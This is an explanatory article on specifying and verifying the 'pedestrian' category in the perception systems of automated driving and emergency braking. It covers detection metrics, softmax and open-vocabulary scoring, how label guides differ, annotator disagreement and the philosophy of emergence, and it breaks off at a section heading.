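# Specifying and verifying object categories in learned perception systems

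## What does an object detector do, and what would it mean to verify one?

An object detector is a program that takes data from a camera or another sensor and returns a list of objects, each with a location, an object category (such as "pedestrian" or "car") and a confidence score. Self-driving cars depend on object detectors, and so do automatic emergency brakes, which are far more common. These brakes slow a car when a crash is imminent and the driver has braked too weakly or not at all. Nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States now have them, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

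Modern detectors learn categories such as "pedestrian" from labelled examples rather than from a programmer's description. This works well enough to save lives, but it is hard to reconcile with safety engineering, which normally starts with a precise statement of what a component must do and then checks the component against it. Nobody has a complete definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels or laser returns.

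### From sensor readings to the brake

A car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a person crossing the road 40 metres ahead. It carries a camera and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance by timing the return of light pulses. Lidar is more common on automated vehicles; automatic brakes on production cars usually rely on a camera, a radar or both. A camera frame of 1,000 by 600 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of 1.8 million whole numbers between 0 and 255. A lidar scan is a list of perhaps a hundred thousand points, each with three coordinates and the strength of the reflection. Neither list has labels showing which numbers correspond to the person.

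*SARFusion* (2026), a paper on combining the two sensors, describes their different weaknesses. An image is rich in detail but does not measure depth directly, so the distance to a far-off or half-hidden person remains ambiguous. Lidar measures depth accurately but returns few points at long range. If its beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically, a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide returns about fifteen points at 50 metres, and three or four at 100.

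The detector turns these numbers into boxes. For camera images, it is a neural network that computes patterns of pixel values, called features, layer by layer. Some recent designs project the features onto a map of the scene from above. Lidar detectors often first sort the points into small cubes or vertical columns to give the network a regular grid. Designers can combine the sensors at several stages. *All You Need for Object Detection* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes fusion of the raw data, of the features, and of the decisions of separate detectors. For the person in the road, the output might be "pedestrian, 40 metres ahead, one metre left of the car's path, 1.7 metres tall, confidence 0.83". The detector may also give a signpost in the same frame a pedestrian score of 0.2, and discard it because the score is below a threshold the engineers chose. A score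 of 0.83 is a probability only if about 83 percent of the detections with that score are correct, which has to be measured.

A single frame contains little information about movement, so a tracker links the boxes of successive frames. *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the tracker gives each object an identifier and matches new detections to the objects it is already tracking. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which extrapolates an object's position from its estimated velocity and then moves the estimate towards the new measurement, moving it further the more reliable the measurement is. After a few frames the system has a track, such as pedestrian number 17 moving to the right at 1.4 metres per second. A prediction module extends the track a few seconds into the future.

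The braking decision compares distance with closing speed. At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres per second and will reach the person in 2.9 seconds. Hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, stops it in about 12 metres. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a rule from the US road safety regulator, requires the system to brake for pedestrians at speeds of up to 73 km/h. At that speed the same braking takes about 26 metres. If the tracker also waits for five consistent frames, at ten frames per second, the car travels another 10 metres. The person must therefore be on the list, in roughly the right place, when the car is still about 36 metres away, or further if the brakes are slow to respond. The category can matter as well as the position, because the same rule requires automatic braking for a vehicle ahead at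 speeds of up to 145 km/h.

Errors carry forward along this chain. If the detector misses the person in every second frame, the tracker may never confirm a track, and the braking logic then has nothing to act on. Some developers, including Wayve and NVIDIA, avoid the hand-overs by training end-to-end systems that map sensor data directly to a planned path. Stratil and colleagues point out that these systems are harder to validate because they lack explicit perception outputs. For example, an engineer can't check whether the car recognised a pedestrian by looking for a bounding box.

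### Counting a detector's errors

Engineers score a detector by comparing its boxes with the ground truth, which is a set of labels for the same data, usually drawn by people and sometimes wrong. They need a rule for when a box matches a label. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

Suppose the labelled box around a person is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector returns a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000, so their intersection over union is 0.6. A common rule counts a box as a match if this ratio is at least 0.5, so this one matches. If the box is 20 pixels off instead, the ratio falls to 2,000/6,000, or 0.33. The scorer then records two errors, a missed person and a false detection, even though the detector did find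 someone there.

A match with the right category is a true positive. A false positive is a reported object with no real counterpart, or a "ghost object", and a false negative is a real object that the detector fails to report. True negatives, places where there is no pedestrian and the detector reports none, play almost no part in detection, because an image contains no natural number of such places. Two ratios do most of the work:

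- miss rate = false negatives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)
- precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

If a test set contains 200 labelled pedestrians and the detector returns 190 boxes, of which 180 match, then it has missed 20 pedestrians and made 10 false detections. Its miss rate is 10 percent and its precision is about 95 percent. Lowering the confidence threshold might produce 230 boxes with 190 matches, which halves the miss rate to 5 percent but reduces precision to about 83 percent. For an emergency brake, changing the threshold trades one danger for another, because a missed pedestrian may die and a false detection may cause the car to brake hard in front of a lorry.

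These ratios omit some kinds of error, how much each error matters, and how errors are spread over time. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, separate errors of existence, such as a missed road user, from errors of classification, such as a pedestrian reported as a cyclist, and errors of state, such as a velocity estimated too low. A box can match an object perfectly and still have a velocity estimate that makes the car brake too late. A plain miss rate also gives a person 80 metres away on the pavement the same weight as one 15 metres away in the lane. Because it is an average over frames, it doesn't show whether misses happen in a row. If a 10 percent miss rate were independent between frames, the detector would miss the same person in five consecutive frames only once in 100,000 such sequences. In practice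 misses cluster, because the conditions that cause them, such as a dark coat against a dark wall, are much the same a tenth of a second later.

### Specification, verification and validation

A specification is a precise statement of what a system or component must do. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification was the right one. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses the traditional definitions, in which verification establishes that engineers built the system correctly and validation establishes that they built the right system.

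The American braking rule illustrates both verification and validation. It requires a car to make no contact with a pedestrian mannequin in a set of track tests, in daylight and in darkness. NHTSA specifies the mannequin's properties, the speeds and the lighting, so a test team can verify that a car passes without defining a pedestrian, because the mannequin stands in for one. Validation would establish whether a car that stops for the mannequin also stops for people. The tests in darkness reflect that concern, since 77 percent of the 6,272 pedestrians who died in US traffic in 2019 died in the dark.

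Carmakers are finding the standard hard to meet. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, according to the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. NHTSA also asked for data on false braking, which a rule about mannequins alone would not limit.

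A specification also needs to state the system's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to work. The National Academies give the example of a driver assistance system meant only for freeways in daytime and good weather. Such a system should not operate in other conditions, so it has to detect when it is in them. Satellite positioning can identify the freeway, but detecting fog or rain may depend on a camera and another learned component, which has its own error rate.

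### The condition that nobody can write down

For software, engineers like to give a specification the following form, where f is the program, P a condition on the input and Q a condition on the output:

for every input x: if P(x) holds, then Q(x, f(x)) holds.

A sorting program is an easy case for verification. Its output must contain the same numbers as the input list, in ascending order. Each of these terms has an exact meaning, and a proof can cover every finite list, including those nobody has tested.

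Verification is possible for some neural networks. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) cites ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Other researchers built a neural network version of it and proved several safety properties. The network's inputs are quantities with a known meaning, such as the position of an intruding aircraft, and its outputs are manoeuvres, so a requirement can be written as a set of inequalities between numbers. The network does not have to find the other aircraft in a picture, because sensors and communications supply its position.

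For the pedestrian detector, P would have to be "x is an image that contains a pedestrian", and Q something like "the output has a matching box for every pedestrian in x". The program f is no obstacle in principle, because its arithmetic is fully known. The difficulty is in defining P and Q. There are 256 to the power of 1,800,000 possible frames of 1,000 by 600 pixels, a number with more than four million digits. Almost all of these frames look like static. Some of the rest show pedestrians, in every posture, coat and kind of weather, and nobody knows a rule that picks those images out. Girard-Satabin and colleagues add that trying to write one is circular, because anyone who could determine without mistakes how many pedestrians an image contains and where they are would already have solved the detection problem.

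Breaking a concept such as "pedestrian" into parts does not help much. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) gives a logical formula under which an object is a pedestrian if it has two distinct legs, two distinct arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected. The logic is exact, but "leg" and "torso" are no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian".

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017; first version July 2016), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry explained that formal verification needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. They asked what the property could be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects, and concluded that writing one is hard and perhaps impossible. They recommended specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead, for instance that it keeps a minimum distance from any object while moving,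 and leaving the learned component without an exact specification of its own. They thought an approximate specification, inferred from the component's behaviour, could suffice for testing it. Their proposal has the advantage that distance is measurable, but somebody must still work out how often, and in which situations, the detector may fail before the car comes too close.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) observes that realistic inputs usually have no precise mathematical definition. Researchers who want to prove something about the network itself therefore most often settle for proofs about small regions around the training examples. These regions are easy to define exactly, but they contain only near-copies of training images, so an image of a person in an unfamiliar posture may lie outside all of them.

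ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, implicitly assumes that all functionality can be specified. Hoss and colleagues report the view that perception cannot meet this assumption and so cannot be fully verified either. The National Academies likewise find it unclear how one would specify that an image contains a car, and conclude that verification has to rely on testing. In their account, a set of training examples replaces the written specification. The set will always be incomplete, since no one can collect every camera image together with every lidar scan that might accompany it. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between known examples should receive an output between their labels, but some learning algorithms do not behave that way. The specification can also be wrong, because people draw the boxes and choose the categories, and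 an annotator may overlook a pedestrian.

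## How does a perception system acquire the category "pedestrian"?

Detectors for road vehicles mostly learn the category "pedestrian" from boxes that people have drawn around objects and labelled from a fixed list. Open-vocabulary detectors learn to match parts of an image with phrases, so a user can ask for "pedestrian" or "person on a scooter" without retraining the detector. Object-centric learning, still mainly a research topic, groups pixels into objects without naming them. When objects are named, someone has to decide whether a person pushing a bicycle, sitting in a wheelchair or standing on a scooter is a pedestrian, and organisations have made different choices.

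### A fixed list and labelled examples

Supervised learning begins with a list of categories. The list for nuScenes, a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore, has 23 entries. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong et al., 2025) describes how the dataset was labeled. The nuScenes team chose 1,000 driving scenes and took two frames from each second. For every object in these frames, annotators at the firm Scale AI drew a box, chose one of the 23 categories and added attributes such as how visible the object was. Scale AI did not document its quality checks. The nuScenes team added its own checks and found several missing labels by rendering the boxes as video. It also discarded any box with no lidar or radar points inside, so a person far down the road who appears only in the camera image is absent from the ground truth.

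Training then turns the labels into a category. For each candidate box, the network computes a raw score z for every category on the list. A function called softmax converts the K raw scores into shares that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) ÷ (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

The cross-entropy loss measures how far these shares are from the label. If y is the category the annotator chose, the loss is

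L = −ln p_y

Suppose the list is "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "car", and a box with a person in it gets raw scores of 2, 1 and −1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, so the shares are 70.5, 25.9 and 3.5 percent. The loss is −ln 0.705, or 0.35, if the annotator wrote "pedestrian", and 1.35 if the annotator wrote "cyclist". The training program calculates how each weight in the network affected the loss and adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. With the label "pedestrian", training pushes the pedestrian score up in proportion to 1 − 0.705 and the other two scores down in proportion to their shares. Another term in the loss corrects the position and size of the box.

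The program repeats this step for many boxes. Nothing in the procedure refers to legs, walking or people. Any pattern that separates the boxes labelled "pedestrian" from the rest, including a strip of pavement in the background, will lower the loss.

Softmax can give a category a high share even when the object belongs to none of the listed categories. Suppose a deer steps into the road and gets raw scores of −3 for pedestrian, −4 for cyclist and −6 for car. These scores are appropriately low, since a deer is none of the three. But each is 5 less than the person's score for the same category, and softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The shares are therefore the same as before, and the output is "pedestrian" at 70.5 percent.

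Designers usually reduce this problem by adding a "background" category for regions in which annotators marked nothing. If background has a raw score of 0, its share for the deer is 93 percent and the detector reports no object, which is no more useful for braking. Unless the developers add a separate method for rejecting unlisted objects, the detector either mislabels the deer or puts it in the same category as the tarmac.

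### Categories from phrases

An open-vocabulary detector takes the category's name as an input. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Meta that accepts an image and a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and returns the outline of every matching object. An encoder trained on images and text together turns both inputs into vectors that the network can compare. Further layers combine the phrase with the image features and give each candidate object a score for whether it matches the phrase. The network also produces a presence score, which estimates whether the concept occurs anywhere in the image, and multiplies each match score by it. If the presence score for "pedestrian" is 0.9 and a candidate's match score is 0.8, the result is 0.72. In an empty street with a presence score of 0.05, a candidate with the same match score would get 0.04.

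The main difference from softmax is that each phrase has its own scale. *CoCo-SAM3* (2026), a paper on conflicts between phrases, gives the formula that SAM 3 applies at each pixel, a sigmoid:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a))

Here a is the raw score for one phrase. If a phrase-based detector gave the deer the same raw scores as before, the deer would get 4.7 percent for "pedestrian", 1.8 percent for "cyclist" and 0.2 percent for "car". These numbers do not have to add up to 100, so all three can be low. If the user adds the phrase "deer", the detector may well find the animal.

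This approach has two drawbacks. A person pushing a bicycle can score highly for both "pedestrian" and "cyclist", so the system needs a further rule for choosing between them. A braking system also needs its phrases in advance, so the engineers are again writing a list. They can extend it in a minute, but the system still won't report an object that nobody thought to name.

The training data determine which objects a phrase refers to, as they do for the categories in a fixed list. For SAM 3, Meta assembled 5.2 million images with 4 million different phrases and 52 million outlines. One AI model proposed phrases for each image and another drew candidate outlines. Human annotators, and later AI models trained on their judgments, checked whether each outline was good and whether any object matching the phrase had been missed. People then corrected the cases that failed. The data also include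 "hard negatives", phrases that are plausible for an image but wrong, as "cyclist" might be for someone walking beside a bicycle.

Carion and colleagues accept that the task is ambiguous. "Mouse" can be an animal or a device, "large" is a matter of opinion, and a mirror may or may not include its frame. They note that large fixed lists have similar trouble, but curators can reduce it by choosing the categories carefully and defining each one. For SAM 3, they collected test labels from three experts and allowed more than one reading to count as correct. Users can also refine a phrase by marking examples in the image, but only if the examples fit the phrase. If someone types "fish" and marks only a tail, they call the model's behaviour "undefined".

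SAM 3 scored an average precision of 48.8 on LVIS, a benchmark with over a thousand categories, without having trained on it. The previous best was 38.5. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and combines misses and false detections over many confidence thresholds. Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026) doubled the speed to 32 frames per second on a data-centre processor, for video with a medium number of objects. According to Meta, SAM 3 has trouble with specialist terms such as "platelet" without further training on labelled examples, and it does not support long descriptions such as "the second to last book from the right on the top shelf".

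If a bare name is ambiguous, a better definition might help. Gare, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *DetPO*, tested this with general-purpose multimodal language models, which can return boxes in answer to a written request. They used 20 datasets, ranging from aerial photographs to X-rays and sport, with ten labelled examples for each category. Their method works as follows:

1. The model describes what the labelled examples of a category have in common, and then how they differ from the other categories.
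2. The model searches the training images using this description.
3. The program picks out the worst missed objects and the most confident false detections.
4. The model rewrites the definition, broadening it to take in a missed object or tightening it to exclude a false one.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the score stops improving, and the best version on a separate set of images wins.

In one ball game, "black jersey" was removed from the definition of an action after a player was missed, and "actively jumping" was added after a false detection. The definition of "soft plastic" first described it as often transparent, flexible and wrinkled. The final version adds that the plastic may hold contents, has no rigid structure and takes the shape of the surface it lies on.

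With the rewritten definitions, the average precision of Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model, rose from 11.9 to 19.4. Also asking the model whether each box really contained the category raised the score to 21.6, but the model then missed more objects. With both steps, Google's Gemini 3 Pro went from 23.8 to 26.3. An older specialist detector trained on the same few labels scored 33.4, so rewriting the definitions was not yet as effective as training. The definitions hardly helped on medical images, probably because the models were too weak on those images to begin with.

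Anyone can read a definition of this kind, since it is in English, but it falls short of the missing specification for "pedestrian" because the procedure selects whatever wording makes one model do well on a handful of examples. If none of the ten pedestrians uses a wheelchair, the procedure will never broaden the definition in response to a missed wheelchair user.

### Grouping without names

Object-centric learning uses no labels or phrases. In a common method, slot attention, a network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each small patch. The program then divides the patches among a few other vectors, called slots. It computes how well each patch fits each slot and applies softmax to the scores, over slots rather than categories. With two slots, a patch that scores 2 for one and 0 for the other goes 88 percent to the first and 12 percent to the second. The program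 updates each slot from the patches assigned to it and repeats the division a few times.

A decoder then rebuilds the image from the slots alone, and training reduces the difference between the rebuilt image and the original. Because there are only a few slots, and the parts of an object tend to predict one another, it is usually efficient to use one slot per object. In video, a person's head, coat and legs also move together, which gives them another reason to share a slot. The same applies to the deer, and this training doesn't rely on a list of categories that could omit it.

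Slot attention groups image patches without naming the groups. Its output may show, for example, that slot 4 covers a certain 300 patches, but not that slot 4 is a person. The grouping may also be wrong for driving. Too few slots can merge two people walking side by side into one object, and too many can separate a coat from the trousers below it. The loss rewards good reconstruction, which either grouping may provide. Slot attention's early successes were on computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes. For photographs, researchers often have the decoder reconstruct the features of a large pretrained network instead of the pixels. If a car must treat pedestrians differently from other objects, someone still has to name the groups, which again requires labels or phrases.

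### What the label guide decides

Annotators follow a label guide, and its rules for borderline cases define much of the category. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (Vats, Rathee and Davis, 2025) reproduces the rules for pedestrians in the public dataset of Waymo, the robotaxi company. Someone riding a kick scooter (electric or not), a Segway or a skateboard is labeled a pedestrian, with a single box around the person and the device, while someone riding a bicycle is labeled a cyclist. Annotators don't label mannequins, statues, posters, reflections or people inside vehicles, but they do label people standing on the back of a flatbed truck.

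The rules on children show how much such choices affect the count. An adult and the small child they are holding share one box. If the child is in a stroller that the adult is pushing, each gets a box and counts as a separate pedestrian, and the child's box excludes the stroller. A detector that reports one person in both cases therefore makes an error only in the stroller case.

Annotation guides also need a rule for people with bicycles. Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, explain that guides often define a pedestrian as someone walking or standing and a rider as someone riding a bicycle or scooter. Under these definitions, a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, but a cyclist sitting on the saddle at a red light is neither walking nor riding. The widely used solution is to label anyone with at least one foot on the ground a pedestrian. This rule is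 easy to remember, but it changes a cyclist's label to pedestrian when they stop at the light and back to rider when they set off again.

Organisations disagree most visibly about wheelchairs. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) covers street scenes in European cities. *PMMA* (2026), from Polytechnique Montréal, focuses on people with canes, walkers and wheelchairs. Scale has its own guide for labelling lidar data, and ASAM's *Enumeration PedestrianCategory* is part of a standard for describing simulated traffic.

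| Source | Category for a person in a wheelchair |
|---|---|
| EuroCity Persons | rider, of the type "wheelchair" |
| PMMA | pedestrian, with separate labels for a person alone, a person being pushed and the pair together |
| Scale | "pedestrian with object" |
| ASAM | vehicle (the older option, a type of pedestrian, is deprecated) |
| nuScenes, full list | pedestrian, of the type "wheelchair" |
| nuScenes, detection task | void |

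The last row comes from the supplement to *nuScenes*, the paper that introduced the dataset. For the detection task, *nuScenes* reduces the 23 categories to 10 by merging similar ones and removing those with fewer than 10,000 labels. Adults, children, construction workers and police officers all become "pedestrian". Wheelchairs, strollers, animals, debris and "personal mobility" devices, such as scooters and Segways, become "void".

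These cases are rare in *data card nuScenes*, which lists 208,240 boxes for adults but only 1,072 for strollers, 503 for wheelchairs and 395 for personal mobility. At two labelled frames per second, a single wheelchair in view for ten seconds accounts for 20 boxes, so the number of different wheelchair users must be much smaller than 503. Rarity alone does not explain why these classes were left out of the pedestrian category, because children, with 2,066 boxes, and police officers, with 727, were kept in it.

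In the detection task, the scorer has no label for an object marked "void". A detector can therefore miss every wheelchair user in the dataset without changing its miss rate. If it reports one as a pedestrian, the report matches no label and counts as a false detection. A network trained on the same 10 categories is also trained to treat wheelchair users as background.

Other datasets would not easily fill the gap. In *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues labelled over 90,000 people in six well-known driving datasets by age, means of transport and other attributes. They found children, wheelchair users and users of personal mobility devices extremely under-represented. Pooling datasets would add examples, but the datasets' labelling guides define categories differently. Waymo labels scooter riders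 as pedestrians, whereas *MicroVision* (2026), a dataset filmed from bicycles and e-scooters, has a separate "e-scooterist" category. *MOTChallenge* (2020), a benchmark for tracking people in video, counts cyclists and skaters as targets alongside people on foot. It neither rewards nor penalises the detection of people who are sitting or lying down, whereas MicroVision labels a person sitting down as a pedestrian.

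*Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) reports a conflict of this sort. The study had to drop 75 PMMA images from its tests because its own annotators agreed that the wheelchairs in them were powered, while PMMA describes them as self-propelled.

A guide also affects labels only if annotators follow it. Vats and colleagues found frames in the Waymo data whose labels follow a rule, and frames from moments later in the same scene whose labels break it. To measure compliance, they had to manually assemble a set of 101 images whose labels follow the guide throughout.

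They used these images to test whether software could follow the guide instead. Each system had to outline the pedestrians, given either the single word "Pedestrian", a condensed set of rules or the full guide. The score was the average intersection over union per image, in percent. Grounded SAM, a phrase-based system, scored 75.0 with the single word and 20.4 with the full guide, and LISA-13B fell from 66.7 to 20.2. These drops are unsurprising because neither system was built for long texts, but they mean that pasting in the guide cannot fix the meaning of "pedestrian" for such a system. Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model from 2025, scored 67.8 with the single word and 69.0 with the full guide.

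Vats and colleagues reached 80.6 by running Gemini in a loop. Their program retrieves the eight rules most relevant to the scene, one copy of the model marks the pedestrians, and another checks the result against the rules and returns it for correction. Each call takes about a second, acceptable for labelling but far too slow for braking. The loop also makes mistakes that a person would not. In one image it left out an umbrella, which the guide includes with the pedestrian, because it applied the rule about objects longer than two metres.

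### When annotators disagree

Schwirten and colleagues argue that no guide, however long, could settle every case. Their example is the foot-on-the-ground rule, which works when both feet are visible. Often a car or the bicycle itself hides one of them, or the image is too blurred to tell. Adding a rule for hidden feet would still leave cases that neither the new rule nor the old ones cover, and no finite set of rules will cover everything that might turn up on a street. A long guide also causes errors, because annotators cannot remember dozens of rules while they work.

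A labelling guide can cover every case on paper by including a default, such as "if in doubt, label the person as a pedestrian", but annotators still have to judge whether they are in doubt, and they differ about that too. Defaults vary between guides, and the choice affects training. Waymo's annotators leave an object unlabelled if they cannot tell from the camera image whether it is a pedestrian. An unlabelled person normally counts as background, so the network learns to report nothing there. For EuroCity Persons, annotators draw an "ignore region" around a doubtful case, which developers can leave out of training and scoring.

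Disagreement among annotators is common even in good conditions. Fernández Llorca and colleagues had five annotators label sample images together in one room, compare answers and write down the rules they arrived at. The five then separately labelled the same 5,400 people, all of them fairly large in the image. They still disagreed about the means of transport (on foot, wheelchair, bicycle or personal mobility device) in 2 to 12 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. These figures include cases in which one annotator chose "unclear".

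Some properties are much harder to agree on than others. In the wheelchair benchmark, pairs of annotators agreed perfectly on whether somebody was sitting in the wheelchair, but their Cohen's kappa for how much something else hid the wheelchair was 0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Schwirten and colleagues propose a measure of ambiguity for individual objects. Several annotators answer the question "is this a human being?" with yes, no or "can't tell". If n is the number of answers and n_yes, n_no and n_? are the numbers of each kind, the ambiguity α is

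α = 1 − γ × 2 × | n_yes ÷ (n − n_?) − ½ |, where γ = 1 − n_? ÷ n

Suppose that six of ten annotators answer yes, two answer no and two answer "can't tell". The share of definite answers, γ, is 0.8, and the share of yes among them is 6/8, or 0.75, which is 0.25 away from an even split. Doubling that distance gives 0.5, multiplying by γ gives 0.4, and subtracting the result from 1 gives an ambiguity, α, of 0.6. Ten yes answers would give an α of 0, and five yes and five no would give 1. α is also set to 1 if everyone answers "can't tell". A majority vote would label both the first object and the one with ten yes answers "human", and the detector would train on both with the same weight.

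To test whether ambiguous labels do harm, the researchers trained one pedestrian detector on all of the EuroCity Persons training data and another of the same design on that data without the objects whose ambiguity was 0.65 or higher. The object in the example above would have remained in the second training set. The dataset does not record individual annotators' answers, so the researchers estimated them with a model that had been accurate on this dataset in earlier work.

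The detector trained on the pruned data had higher precision, and inspecting the errors confirmed that ambiguous training examples had contributed to false detections. Its recall (1 minus the miss rate) fell slightly in every test. On the benchmark's combined score, which averages the miss rate over a range of false-detection rates, it did better except in tests that included heavily occluded people.

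The exception arises because ambiguous objects are more likely to be occluded, so pruning them removes a disproportionate number of people who are partly behind something. The detector then has fewer examples of them to learn from, and its recall fell most on the part of the test set in which 40 to 80 percent of the person is hidden.

This is one experiment with one detector design and one dataset. It concerns only whether an object is human, so it doesn't show what happens when annotators disagree about pedestrians and riders. Schwirten and colleagues recommend pruning to save training time and annotation costs, but warn that developers should first check which kinds of object it would remove. This check is essential for an emergency brake, because a child stepping out from between two parked cars is heavily hidden at first.

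## Why can the category not be deduced from pixels or from a network's parts?

Discussions of AI often call abilities such as recognising pedestrians "emergent", which can mean two things. The first is about meaning. The term "pedestrian" does not occur in any description of pixels or weights, so nobody can derive the category from them by calculation until somebody defines it. The second is about behaviour. A trained network's weights determine what it will do with a given image, but engineers can usually find out what that is only by running it. The difference matters for verification because better mathematics or faster computers may help engineers predict behaviour but cannot supply the definition.

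### A word missing from the premises

If a word does not occur in the premises of a deduction, any conclusion that contains it would still follow with another word in its place. For example, one can prove from the pixel values in a camera frame that the frame either contains a pedestrian or does not, but the same proof works if "pedestrian" is replaced with "bicycle".

The philosopher Ernest Nagel included this point in his account of reduction in *The Structure of Science* (1961). He argued that deriving the laws of one science from those of another also requires statements that connect the terms the two sciences do not share. Philosophers call these statements bridge laws, or bridge definitions when they settle what a term means.

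Gases are the standard example. For N molecules of mass m in a container of volume V, Newton's mechanics gives the pressure p on the walls:

pV = ⅔ × N × (average of ½mv²)

Here v is the speed of a molecule. Temperature does not appear in the formula and cannot be derived from mechanics alone. The bridge from mechanics to temperature is the statement that the average of ½mv² equals 3/2 × kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Substituting this into the formula gives pV = NkT, the gas law that experimenters had already found.

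For a detector, the bridge definition would read "frame x contains a pedestrian if and only if its pixel values satisfy condition C". Nobody knows such a condition, and for single frames there is reason to think none exists. In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, a set of slides on why complex systems fail, Rushby describes supervenience, a relation in which nothing can differ at the higher level without some difference at the lower one. Temperature, for example, supervenes on the motion of molecules. Whether a frame contains a pedestrian does not supervene on its pixels, because a lifelike mannequin in a doorway and a person standing in the same place can produce the same pixel values, at least when they are far enough away to cover only a few dozen pixels. Waymo's label guide includes the person and excludes the mannequin, so any formula that uses only the pixel values must get one of them wrong.

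More sensor data would settle many of these cases, since people move and posters are flat. But membership also depends partly on definitions and purposes, which sensors can't measure. When ASAM deprecated its option for wheelchair users as a type of pedestrian and made them vehicles, it changed their category without changing any sensor reading. A traffic code may give the same people the priority of someone on foot, whatever their label in a dataset. The right grouping also depends on its use. An emergency braking system could group pedestrians and cyclists together because the car would injure either, while a program that predicts where they will be in two seconds has to separate them.

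The category "pedestrian" cannot be deduced from pixels, so labels supply it one example at a time, and training fits a function to those labels. The fitted function does not define "pedestrian". If it did, the detector could never be wrong about pedestrians, because anything it reported as a pedestrian would be one.

### What the weights determine

The question of whether a system's behaviour can be deduced from its parts is older than neural networks. In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, Broad (1925) considered wholes made of parts in a particular arrangement. He called a whole's characteristic properties emergent if nobody could deduce them, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other wholes. Broad accepted that the parts determine the whole, since silver and chlorine combined in the right way always give silver chloride. But the law linking the compound's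 properties to those of its elements seemed to be unique to that compound, so chemists could discover it only by studying samples. By contrast, he thought somebody who had never seen a clock could predict how it would run from its construction and the general behaviour of springs and rigid bodies.

By Broad's test, a detector is like a clock, because its operation requires no law that holds only for detectors. It consists of multiplications, additions and a few simple functions, which work exactly as they do in a spreadsheet. If a network performs 50 billion multiplications per frame, someone with the weights and the frame could calculate the boxes by hand in about 1,600 years, at one multiplication per second.

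In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a phenomenon "strongly emergent" when truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from lower-level truths. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains could not deduce what it is like to see red. He lists neural networks among systems whose high-level behaviour can be deduced, though perhaps with great difficulty. Max Planck Law's *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?* (2024) likewise concludes that a network's capacity to make predictions is deducible, and adds that "black box" refers to our limited insight into how the network's numbers translate into meaning.

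Reducing a phenomenon to simple laws doesn't make it easy to deduce the phenomenon from those laws, even when that is possible in principle. Physicists knew every fundamental law needed to explain superconductivity, the complete loss of electrical resistance in some cold materials, thirty years before they managed to explain it.

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) offers a more modest definition that fits this situation. A state of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules governing the parts and the external conditions, but only by simulation, applying the rules step by step. Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, played on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell stays alive only if two or three were. One starting pattern of five cells, the R pentomino,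 grows irregularly, scatters debris across the grid and settles down after 1,103 steps. As far as anyone knows, the only way to discover this is to run the game. Bedau argues that even a vastly more powerful calculator would have to take every step, though it would take them faster, so the need to simulate does not come from human limitations.

Of these concepts, weak emergence best describes a trained detector. It applies to training because nobody can tell by inspecting the code and the labelled images which pedestrians the finished network will miss. It also applies to the finished network because, for most images, there is no known shorter way to get the output than computing it layer by layer.

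A detector of fixed size is simpler than Life. Because Life can imitate any computer, no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will ever stabilise. A detector, by contrast, has a finite number of possible frames and takes a fixed number of steps on each, so running it on all of them would answer every question about its output. There are far too many frames to do this, but for some properties researchers can instead prove what a network does over a whole region of inputs at once, as they did for the aircraft system ACAS Xu.

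Weak emergence also does not answer the question of meaning. Bedau requires a high-level state to consist entirely of states of the parts. A glider, a small shape that travels across the Life grid, is a particular arrangement of five living cells, so anyone who runs the game can check whether one has appeared. A pedestrian score above 0.5 is also such a state, because the network computes the score. But whether the detector has found the pedestrian depends on who is in the road, which is not a state of the network's parts. An engineer who runs the network learns the score but needs some other way to tell whether it is right.

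### Three frames and one brake

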